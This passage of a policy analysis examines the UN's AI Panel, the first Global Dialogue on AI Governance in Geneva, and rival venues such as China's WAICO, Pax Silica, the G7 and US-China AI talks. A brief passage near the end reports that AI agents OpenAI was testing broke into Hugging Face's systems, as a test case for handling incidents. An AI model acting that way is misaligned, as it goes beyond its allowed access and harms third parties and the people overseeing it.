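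These articles closely follow the Panel's press releases, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese officials think. But they suggest that Beijing sees no need to play down the catastrophic framing when the accident is American. In February, Chinese diplomats had asked for capacity-building to be the Panel's core issue, and the July report only partly met that request.

### Signs of capture so far

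The Panel's first two publications are enough to rule out direct control by Washington or the technology companies. The Panel published the figures on computing power and described a UN-based platform as promising, which it would not have done under Washington's control. It also wrote that safety depends on the companies' goodwill and chose OpenAI's agents for its first brief, which a panel serving those companies would not have done. No government is known to have forced a change to either text.

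Subtler influence is harder to rule out. Critics such as Salvaggio have suggested that warnings about powerful AI amount to free advertising for the industry. On that view, even a critical report would serve the companies, and it is hard to see what evidence could refute the claim. The suspicion that members avoid findings that would embarrass their employers or home governments is more testable, but a test would require the members' declarations of interest, a record of who drafted each passage, and earlier drafts.

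The July report also offers states a way to influence the Panel's work that the resolution did not give them. The Panel may choose its own topics, but the report ends by saying that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This may only be a courtesy to the Assembly that appointed the Panel, but a large bloc could still act on it. The bloc could reasonably ask for a brief on computing power in poor countries, or it could ask for a dozen briefs that left the Panel no time for surveillance.

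Anyone will be able to compare the July 2026 report with the next annual report, due in time for the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, and check whether the passages on mass monitoring, media control and concentrated power are still there. Outsiders have no way of finding out whether members dropped any passages before July 2026.

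## The first Global Dialogue: what governments and others put first

The Panel's co-chairs left policy to the Dialogue, where governments have a seat. Two ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, chaired the Dialogue's first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. They had spent the previous six months consulting governments, companies, academics and campaigners, and had received more than 1,500 written submissions. If read with care, the submissions give a rough idea of what each group wants from the UN on AI.

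### The consultation as a survey

Only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to results IT-Online reported on the opening day. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did AI's social, economic and cultural effects. IT-Online gave no percentages, so the size of the gap between first and second place is unknown.

Ranking first means less than it sounds, because respondents could choose up to four priorities. They were asked which of the seven themes in the Assembly's resolution reflected their "priorities for urgent action", as CCG and GNI's submission shows. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) chose both safety and capacity-building. The UN presumably ranked the themes by how many respondents chose each one. If 90 per cent of governments had chosen capacity-building, it would have ranked above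 safety whether 85 per cent or 20 per cent had chosen safety.

The options also had broad labels. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI covers a chatbot that gives bad medical advice as well as a model that helps someone build a weapon, so respondents who chose it did not necessarily accept the catastrophic framing. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, asked for human control of AI and legal liability for its makers, but also for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". The form split the rights agenda into two options, one for human rights and one for transparency, accountability and oversight, which may have reduced support for each.

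*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), by Aneja and Gupta of the research group Digital Futures Lab, reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Civil society's preference for safety is therefore unlikely to be just a rich-country view. The disagreement seems to be partly between governments of developing countries and campaigners from the same regions.

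The governments' ranking is based on far fewer answers. Even if all 193 UN members had each sent one, governments would account for only about an eighth of the total. More than two-thirds of UN members belong to the G77, so if its governments answered in proportion to their numbers, their priorities would have dominated the ranking regardless of what Europe or the United States wanted.

The respondents were also self-selected. They were people and organisations that follow UN consultations closely enough to write to one, and they probably included few of the 2.2 billion people without an internet connection. More than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, asked for the process to continue after July, but this group was more likely than most to want that.

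Several submissions called for both safety and capacity-building. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) described agreed definitions of red lines as a critical outcome and also called for financing and capacity-building. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed borrowing "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate policy, so that all states would have duties over AI but rich ones would have more. On that principle, rich states would be obliged to pay for poorer countries' capacity.

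Others made requests that would suit their own positions. CCIA wanted companies to take part "on equal footing with governments". OECD (2026) wanted the Dialogue to rely on careful measurement and recommended its own database on AI research, jobs and incidents. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked for an agenda based on international human rights law and close links with the High Commissioner's office.

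### What speakers said in Geneva

Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so 30 UN members did not send one. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. The co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants shortly after the meeting, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the number above 4,200. Some counts may include people who registered but did not come.

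The table matches the main statements with the five framings of AI risk, and the match is only approximate.

| Speaker | What the speaker put first | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Adoption of AI, economic growth and liberty | Regulation as the danger |
| European Union | Independent science, and no race to the bottom | None exactly: weak rules as the danger |
| China, through its state media | Inclusive governance and wider access | Unequal access |
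| South Centre | Finance for capacity-building, with measurable progress | Unequal access |
| Five civil society coalitions | Existing human rights law, precaution and red lines | Harm to human rights, with some catastrophic risk |

The American speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). Aneja and Gupta write of "the absence of the United States", but only its senior officials were absent. By sending an adviser, the administration could state its case without adding to the meeting's prestige. It had little reason to do more, since the meeting had no text for it to block.

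Roberto Viola, who runs the European Commission's digital department, spoke for the EU. He stressed the need for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to attract companies or keep up with rivals. The EU was open to this criticism itself. Tanner and colleagues note that it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months that summer. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, aligned himself with the EU and added that AI might develop "faster than any of us realize".

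China's position is harder to judge, because Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) quotes no Chinese delegate. Its opening sentence describes the Dialogue as calling for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" governance system, although the meeting adopted no text. The article reports António Guterres's remarks on access and protecting children but omits his appeal for controls on autonomous weapons. This selection fits China's emphasis on capacity-building when the Assembly appointed the Panel, but a news agency's choice of quotations is weaker evidence than a delegate's speech.

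The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, argued that governments should carry out the commitments they have already made, with financing and measurable progress. Its position is close to the G77's in New York. The centre also criticised governments for promising capacity-building in the Global Digital Compact two years earlier without creating a fund to pay for it.

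UN agencies used part of the second day to show what they already offer. A UNESCO official counted 623 AI initiatives across 66 UN entities, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Only 87 involved more than one entity, and they included far more software tools and research papers than training. A country that wants trained regulators may therefore get less help from these initiatives than it would expect from their number.

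Guterres tried to cover everyone's concerns. His four priorities were safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, according to *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). He also proposed a child safety pledge, guaranteed access for developing countries and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He made an appeal on autonomous weapons as well, although the Dialogue's mandate is non-military.

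Aneja and Gupta thought that speakers had rarely named who was responsible for the harms they described, and had largely left out warfare and domestic surveillance. The mandate explains why they said little about warfare, but not why they said little about surveillance. The Panel had also declined to name governments when it discussed surveillance in its report the week before.

Campaigners made the most specific demands. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions listed uses of AI that they thought governments should ban or suspend, including mass surveillance by facial recognition and similar methods, social scoring and manipulative design. The list also includes AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats meaningfully worse. With that last item, rights groups took up one of safety researchers' main concerns, but justified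 it by human rights law instead of forecasts about future systems. The coalitions also complained that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part in the meeting and that campaigners had few chances to question governments directly.

### The Co-Chairs' Summary

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September, in their own names. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

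- AI holds promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build "capacity, not access alone".
- Gaps in connectivity, computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
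- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work together.

The words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in these four points of convergence, although most groups in the consultation had put safety first. The United Nations had grouped the resolution's seven themes into four clusters for discussion: opportunities, divides, safe and interoperable AI, and human rights with human oversight. The first two points follow the first two clusters, and the third follows the human rights cluster but leaves out oversight. The only part of the safety cluster that remains is a phrase about "inclusive and interoperable approaches" in the last point.

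The areas of convergence therefore include no separate point on catastrophic risk. The nearest reference is the general advice to weigh opportunities against risks. Access has its own point, with a list of what countries lack and a statement that investment is essential. Human rights also has its own point, but the wording is weaker. It contains a duty to "consider" rights, which is easier to satisfy than a duty to obey the law. The five coalitions had asked the co-chairs to acknowledge that human rights law already applies to AI. Their requests for red lines and a precautionary approach were also left out.

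Delegates may still have discussed safety. The co-chairs listed subjects on which they saw views coming together, so a subject could be missing because delegates disagreed about it. The Center on International Cooperation (2026), in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, quotes the co-chairs as noting elsewhere in the document that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Delegates plainly disagreed about advanced AI, and the United States did not accept that the UN should deal with it at all.

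Child protection is the exception, and probably has the fewest opponents of any part of the safety agenda. Leaders of the G7, including the United States, had made commitments on it in June. A government can support protecting children from deepfakes and manipulative chatbots without taking a position on whether advanced AI could escape human control.

No government had to approve the summary, but its four points contain almost nothing a government would reject. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the ambassadors responsible for it had worked carefully throughout to keep all member states on board, so they may have left out contentious points without being asked.

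### Does capacity-building crowd out safety?

Sessions on opportunities and capacity came before those on safety and human rights, which Aneja and Gupta read as a sign that the UN treats more access to AI as good in itself. Officials who start from that assumption will ask how quickly their country can get AI, but are less likely to ask whether a system works in their hospitals or which companies profit from its spread.

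The Summary is better evidence for this reading than the consultation is. A government could choose both themes on the consultation form without having to pick between them, but a two-day meeting and a list of four points have limited room. Institutional habit probably contributes too, because UN agencies have much more experience running development projects than testing advanced models.

On a contrary reading, no safety rule will hold unless developing countries gain something from it. They can outvote everyone else in the Assembly, and in the internet and cybercrime negotiations many of them judged each text by what it offered them. They may see a safety rule written by rich countries as a way to keep them dependent.

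The strength of this second argument depends on the rule. An incident-reporting system would need many participants, since a failure could show up first in a country that uses the model but did not develop it. Limits on training the most advanced systems would need the United States and China above all, and the two could agree without offering Kenya or Bolivia anything. But a company might then look for a country outside the agreement to train in, and countries with no stake in the rule would have little reason to turn it away.

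The conflict also shrinks if governments spend capacity-building money on training people to test models before ministries buy them. That training serves both aims, while a new data centre does little to make AI safer. The five coalitions asked for capacity-building that strengthens regulators and oversight bodies. The Summary's phrase "capacity, not access alone" allows for this, but a government could equally cite it to ask for more computing power.

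Some people who followed the meeting thought that the UN had already moved beyond capacity-building. On 23 July, officials and experts discussed the summer's summits in private, and several saw the result in Geneva as incomplete but encouraging, according to Tanner and colleagues. They credited the Panel's report with bringing safety and security into the UN's account of AI. Others found the discussion abstract. The group was invited and its members spoke anonymously, so their impressions are a poor measure of wider opinion.

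### Preparing for New York

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the co-chairs of the May 2027 Dialogue, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, both ambassadors to the UN. South Korea has leading technology companies and hosted one of the earlier AI summits. Saint Kitts and Nevis is one of the UN's smallest members and will depend on AI that others build.

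Williams and Cha have a harder task than López and Tammsaar, who could report convergence wherever they saw it. Williams and Cha must produce the "common understandings" for the Compact's review in September 2027 in wording that governments will accept, and they will have only about four months between the Dialogue and the review. If they start from the four points of 2026, which would be easiest, safety will be missing from the initial text and its supporters will have to argue for adding it.

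In November the Center on International Cooperation urged the new co-chairs to use the Panel's work as a scientific guide for the consultations. That could restore the balance by giving more weight to loss of control, which the Panel has written about at length. It could also draw the Panel into the negotiation, because governments would have a new reason to care which issues its next report puts first. In Geneva they were able to welcome the preliminary report without committing to any of it.

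The timetable favours development as a theme, because the UN has scheduled the Dialogue back to back with its annual forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals, which cover subjects such as poverty, health and education. Delegates from development ministries will find it easier to attend both than officials from AI safety institutes will. Civil society groups have asked the co-chairs to keep holding online and regional consultations and to help people from developing countries get visas. They also want the co-chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum in Nairobi, which falls about halfway between the two Dialogues.

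Some participants in the July discussion believed that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting, though the resolution sets no end date. Either way, governments will arrive in New York knowing that the review could change or end the Dialogue. Those that want it to continue will have reason to show a result, even one with little substance.

The UN will also have a new Secretary-General by then, since Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026 after ten years. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that the choice of his successor is critical to the UN's work on AI. Guterres warned about AI for years and proposed much of what became the Compact. His successor could give the subject less attention without changing any mandate.

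The Secretary-General has more practical influence over the two bodies than speeches suggest. The Secretary-General's office staffs both and will propose the Panel's next members when the current terms end in early 2029. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The United States, which could not stop the Assembly from appointing the Panel in February 2026, can therefore block any candidate for the post that will nominate the Panel's next members.

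## Rival venues for AI rules

The United States sent only an adviser to the Geneva Dialogue, but it has been making agreements on AI elsewhere. Since December 2025 it has started a group on the supply of chips and minerals and opened talks on AI with China, while China has founded an international organisation in Shanghai. The theory of displacement predicts that governments with better alternatives will settle the important rules in such venues and leave the UN with little influence. These meetings do not prove the theory, because several of the venues are older than the Panel and some barely deal with safety.

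### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue a month later. On 16 July 2026, nine days after the first Dialogue closed, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

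Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman put the number of founding members at 38, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported. China had become the first member to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November.

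China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). WAICO's functions include harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026).

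A Chinese television report, reproduced by Yicai in July, lists WAICO's priorities as capacity-building, matching countries that have AI technology with those that need it, and supporting the UN, including the Global Digital Compact. It adds that membership will not put "unnecessary" restrictions on any country's AI development (translated from Chinese). Neither account mentions a power to test models or inspect companies. WAICO and the Dialogue therefore overlap on access to AI but hardly at all on catastrophic risk.

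### China's case and its critics

Chinese officials present WAICO as a supplement to the UN. President Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South, according to Botswana Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and China's 2025 action plan on AI governance calls the UN the "main channel". Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, takes a similar view at greater length. It recommends a UN-centred system for AI safety and says countries' different priorities are fragmenting the present one. It also criticises export controls and "technological blockades", in practice mostly American limits on selling chips to China.

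China's position goes beyond access. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh note that Chinese policy documents also address the loss of human control over AI. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October 2026 that AI must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

Basu, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in May 2026, expected China to use WAICO to build agreement among friendly governments and then coordinate their positions at the UN. China already has one group for this purpose, the "Group of Friends" on AI capacity-building, which it chairs with Zambia. The group consists of 80 countries and UN entities and put forward the 2024 resolution on capacity-building. Basu argues that Beijing backs the UN partly because it increasingly believes it can control the organization. He also warns that capacity-building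 can spread censorship, since a Chinese company's model might suppress material on the right to protest wherever a customer uses it.

The coordination he describes is quite likely, but the European Union and the G77 also agree on positions before they negotiate. Coordination would become capture if WAICO members used their votes to keep a subject such as surveillance out of the Panel's reports, but there is no sign of that yet. The claim about control fits the record poorly. Chinese-sponsored texts have often passed at the UN, but UN officials still published the Xinjiang report, and the Panel's first report covered mass surveillance and state control of the media.

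Basu also wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China was proposing. The signatures two months later made that judgement out of date, but not his broader point that many of these governments also value human rights safeguards.

### Pax Silica and the American position

Pax Silica is a group led by the US State Department that aims to secure supplies of semiconductors, rare earths and other things AI depends on. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten signatories, including the EU, Germany, Argentina, Kazakhstan, Costa Rica and El Salvador, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement from the summit favouring economic growth through AI.

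The group's first practical project is a platform that certifies where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from, so that they clear customs faster. It will start as a pilot with Panama's ports. The State Department expects to award three grants or similar agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each.

Pax Silica does not deal with the safety of models, so it can displace the UN only on access. A government that gets chips through Washington has less reason to press for the global AI fund that negotiators left out of the Compact.

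American speeches at the international AI summits fit the same approach. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance presented safety worries as an obstacle to winning the AI race. A year later in New Delhi, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," meaning everything from chips to applications. Basu notes that the administration's AI Action Plan treats diplomacy largely as a way to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

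This and the refusal to "cede authority" that Lovelace announced in February 2026 form a coherent position for the country with the most AI to sell, but the position reduces that country's influence over the rules others write. The United States has also left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promoted rights on the internet, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helped countries build their cyber skills. Basu thinks such withdrawals help Beijing. An American official could reply that the growth statement had 35 signatories, more than WAICO gained at its launch three weeks later.

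### Summits, safety institutes and the G7

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The United Kingdom called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France the AI Action Summit, and India the AI Impact Summit. Governments attend by invitation and make voluntary promises. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris declaration even though it was voluntary. The most lasting product of the series is the International AI Safety Report.

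Several governments also set up AI safety institutes, which employ specialists to test models. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network, whose members compare methods and run joint tests. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

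CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, to test their models before release. In June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most powerful models before release. The order rules out any compulsory licence and gives the lead to the Treasury and the security agencies. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether this early access would be connected to CAISI's testing.

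China is taking a different route. At the ITU's AI summit in July 2026, a Chinese research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their tools for evaluating models. If both efforts last, a ministry in a third country may receive two test reports on the same model, produced by different methods.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. It includes a voluntary code of conduct for developers and a framework for companies to report on how they follow it. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they issued at Évian, France, a month later. They made commitments on child safety and discussed sharing information about AI incidents. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral AI joined them for a working lunch. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and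 Egypt took part as guests.

### Washington and Beijing

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of what they agreed about AI. The table also includes what each leader said when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
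|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status in September | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Leaders' emphasis in November | Opposition to global regulation | Joint work on security risks, and human control |

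According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept "AI" in its own text. Trump uses the new term for AI in general, so the two sides probably mean the same technology. Most specialists, however, use "superintelligence" to mean a future system far more capable than people. An official deciding whether to use the AI safety channel would need to know whether it covers a fault in an ordinary model. The leaders did not settle on a definition in Shenzhen either, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

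No one has published what the "minimum guardrails" in that headline contain. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI.

The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that someone switched the system on.

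The military promise will be important if it holds, but it does not take work away from the Panel or the Dialogue, because the Assembly barred both from military subjects. The incident channel is closer to their work, but it has not taken over a UN function either, because the UN has no procedure for reporting AI incidents.

These talks are fairly easy to reconcile with Trump's refusal of global rules, because an understanding with Beijing gives third countries no vote, creates no official who could rule against Washington, and can be dropped by either side. They are harder to reconcile with the administration's complaint that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies, since China has more influence in bilateral talks than in the 193-member General Assembly.

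China has a similar problem. Wang said in October that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". Governments that joined WAICO to gain a voice might wonder what part they would have in that discussion.

The relationship is also fragile. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new American curbs on AI chips would test it. BigGo Finance reports that the United States had tightened those curbs just before the Shenzhen meeting.

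### Who could check compliance or handle an accident

| Venue | Members | Powers | Produced so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 founding members | None over companies in published accounts | A founding agreement, ratified first by China |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | None; non-binding | A growth statement, a customs pilot |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | None; voluntary promises | Declarations, the International AI Safety Report |
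| Network of institutes | National testing bodies | None of its own; access depends on companies or national law | Joint tests |
| G7 | Seven states and the EU | None; voluntary reporting | A code of conduct, child safety commitments |
| US-China talks | Two states | None published | An agreed incident channel, unpublished guardrails |

None of these venues could verify compliance with an international rule today. The safety institutes come closest, because their staff know how to measure what a model can do. But CAISI works by agreement with five American companies, and Chinese developers have no reason to open their models to an American agency. Participants in the private discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised generally agreed that independent evaluation is needed beyond the institutes.

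If states ever agreed to limit the computing power used to train a model, the Pax Silica platform could help inspectors check compliance, a use its sponsors do not advertise. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were, and the platform's system for certifying shipments would be a start. But China would not accept records kept by a group formed largely to reduce dependence on it.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The breach is a fair test of how the venues would deal with an incident. Both companies are American, so neither a US-China channel nor WAICO would have had an obvious role. CAISI has an agreement with OpenAI and could have asked to examine the agents. The UN Panel's brief, published two months later, helped other governments learn from the case but came too late to contain it.

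The channel between China and the US would be much more useful if an AI agent from a laboratory in one country damaged a power grid in the other, because a quick call could stop officials from mistaking an accident for an attack. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But if the same agent shut down hospitals in Ghana, nothing published about the channel would oblige either government to tell Ghana. This gap supports the case for a UN reporting system, though no one has given the UN the staff or authority to run one.

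### Which venues need the UN

WAICO relies most on the UN for legitimacy. Its founders cite the Charter and promise to carry out the Compact, and the Chinese foreign ministry made a point of reporting that António Guterres attended the signing. Without that connection, WAICO would look more like a club run by its host. Pax Silica, the G7 and the two leading powers can do without the UN's approval, since their authority comes from chips, markets and the companies they host.

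The Panel can only review existing research, so it needs the institutes' published results more than they need its reports. Washington and Beijing might still find the Panel useful for definitions. They use different names for the technology, and either could adopt the Panel's definition of "loss of control" without accepting the other's wording. Unofficial talks have done some of the preparatory work. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes a US-China dialogue among experts that has run for seven years, with shared concern over cyber and biological risks from AI.

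### Three judgements about many venues

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh see the number of venues as a weakness and want the UN at the centre. They argue that AI risks cross borders while rules differ from place to place, and governments that dislike one body can turn to another. Having many venues is hardest on small foreign ministries, which cannot staff a Dialogue, a summit, a WAICO council and an ITU conference in the same month. But a single venue would not make governments agree, and with the United States opposed, giving the UN sole authority over AI rules might result in no rules at all.

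Others think the UN can connect the venues, and its Geneva meeting included a session called a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to do this. Some participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues saw views on risk converging across forums, partly because the Panel and the International AI Safety Report cover many of the same problems. More than one called Geneva the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Connecting the venues is the most realistic role for the UN at present, but agreeing on a list of risks is much easier than agreeing on who must act on them. The UN also cannot make Pax Silica or the G7 report to it.

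A third view is that an agreement between the United States and China would matter more than anything done in the wider forums. Its argument is that the two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so training limits that bound only them would cover most of the danger. This is a good argument about the risk of losing control of the most advanced systems. It is much weaker for harms that come from how people use AI, such as a police force's misuse of facial recognition, and it weakens for all risks as cheaper open models spread.

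An agreement between major powers can also be taken to the UN later. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves in the 1960s, then brought it to the General Assembly, which endorsed it. The treaty made the International Atomic Energy Agency responsible for verification. If AI rules followed a similar sequence, the UN would seem irrelevant for years and become important late in the process. But the nuclear powers had a draft treaty to bring, while the United States and China have so far jointly published only a few sentences on AI.

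The evidence that rival venues are displacing the UN is mixed. The United States prefers other venues, as the theory predicts, while China has built its own but still works through the UN. Governments with leading AI companies have not agreed on binding rules for testing or disclosure in any venue. The UN has so far lost less influence to its rivals than their number suggests, mainly because those venues have decided little.

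### What membership lists leave out

The signature counts for WAICO (38) and Pax Silica (24) are not directly comparable. WAICO's members are states that signed a treaty, which most had not yet ratified in November. Pax Silica's signatories endorsed a declaration with no legal force, and they include both the EU and some of its member states.

The lists also overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Brazil also signed the agreement, a month after attending the G7 as a guest. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue, and Costa Rica, another new member, had supplied one of the two diplomats who led the talks on the Panel. These governments seem to consider the groups compatible. WAICO's terms, as Chinese media describe them, allow members to work with anyone.

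Attendance is no better a guide. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the Shanghai conference where WAICO began, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). But the event was also a trade fair with more than 400,000 visits, so some ministers may have come to do business as well as, or instead of, signing a treaty.

Influence is harder to count than membership. It would show when a company delayed a release because of a shared test, a government reported an accident it could have hidden, or a member voted against the host that trains its officials. Dependence can also grow without a country joining anything. Basu points out that Chinese companies such as Huawei already hold critical positions in the AI infrastructure of several countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, and American firms dominate cloud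 services in many others. A government that has joined neither WAICO nor Pax Silica may still find that its choices about AI depend on one supplier.
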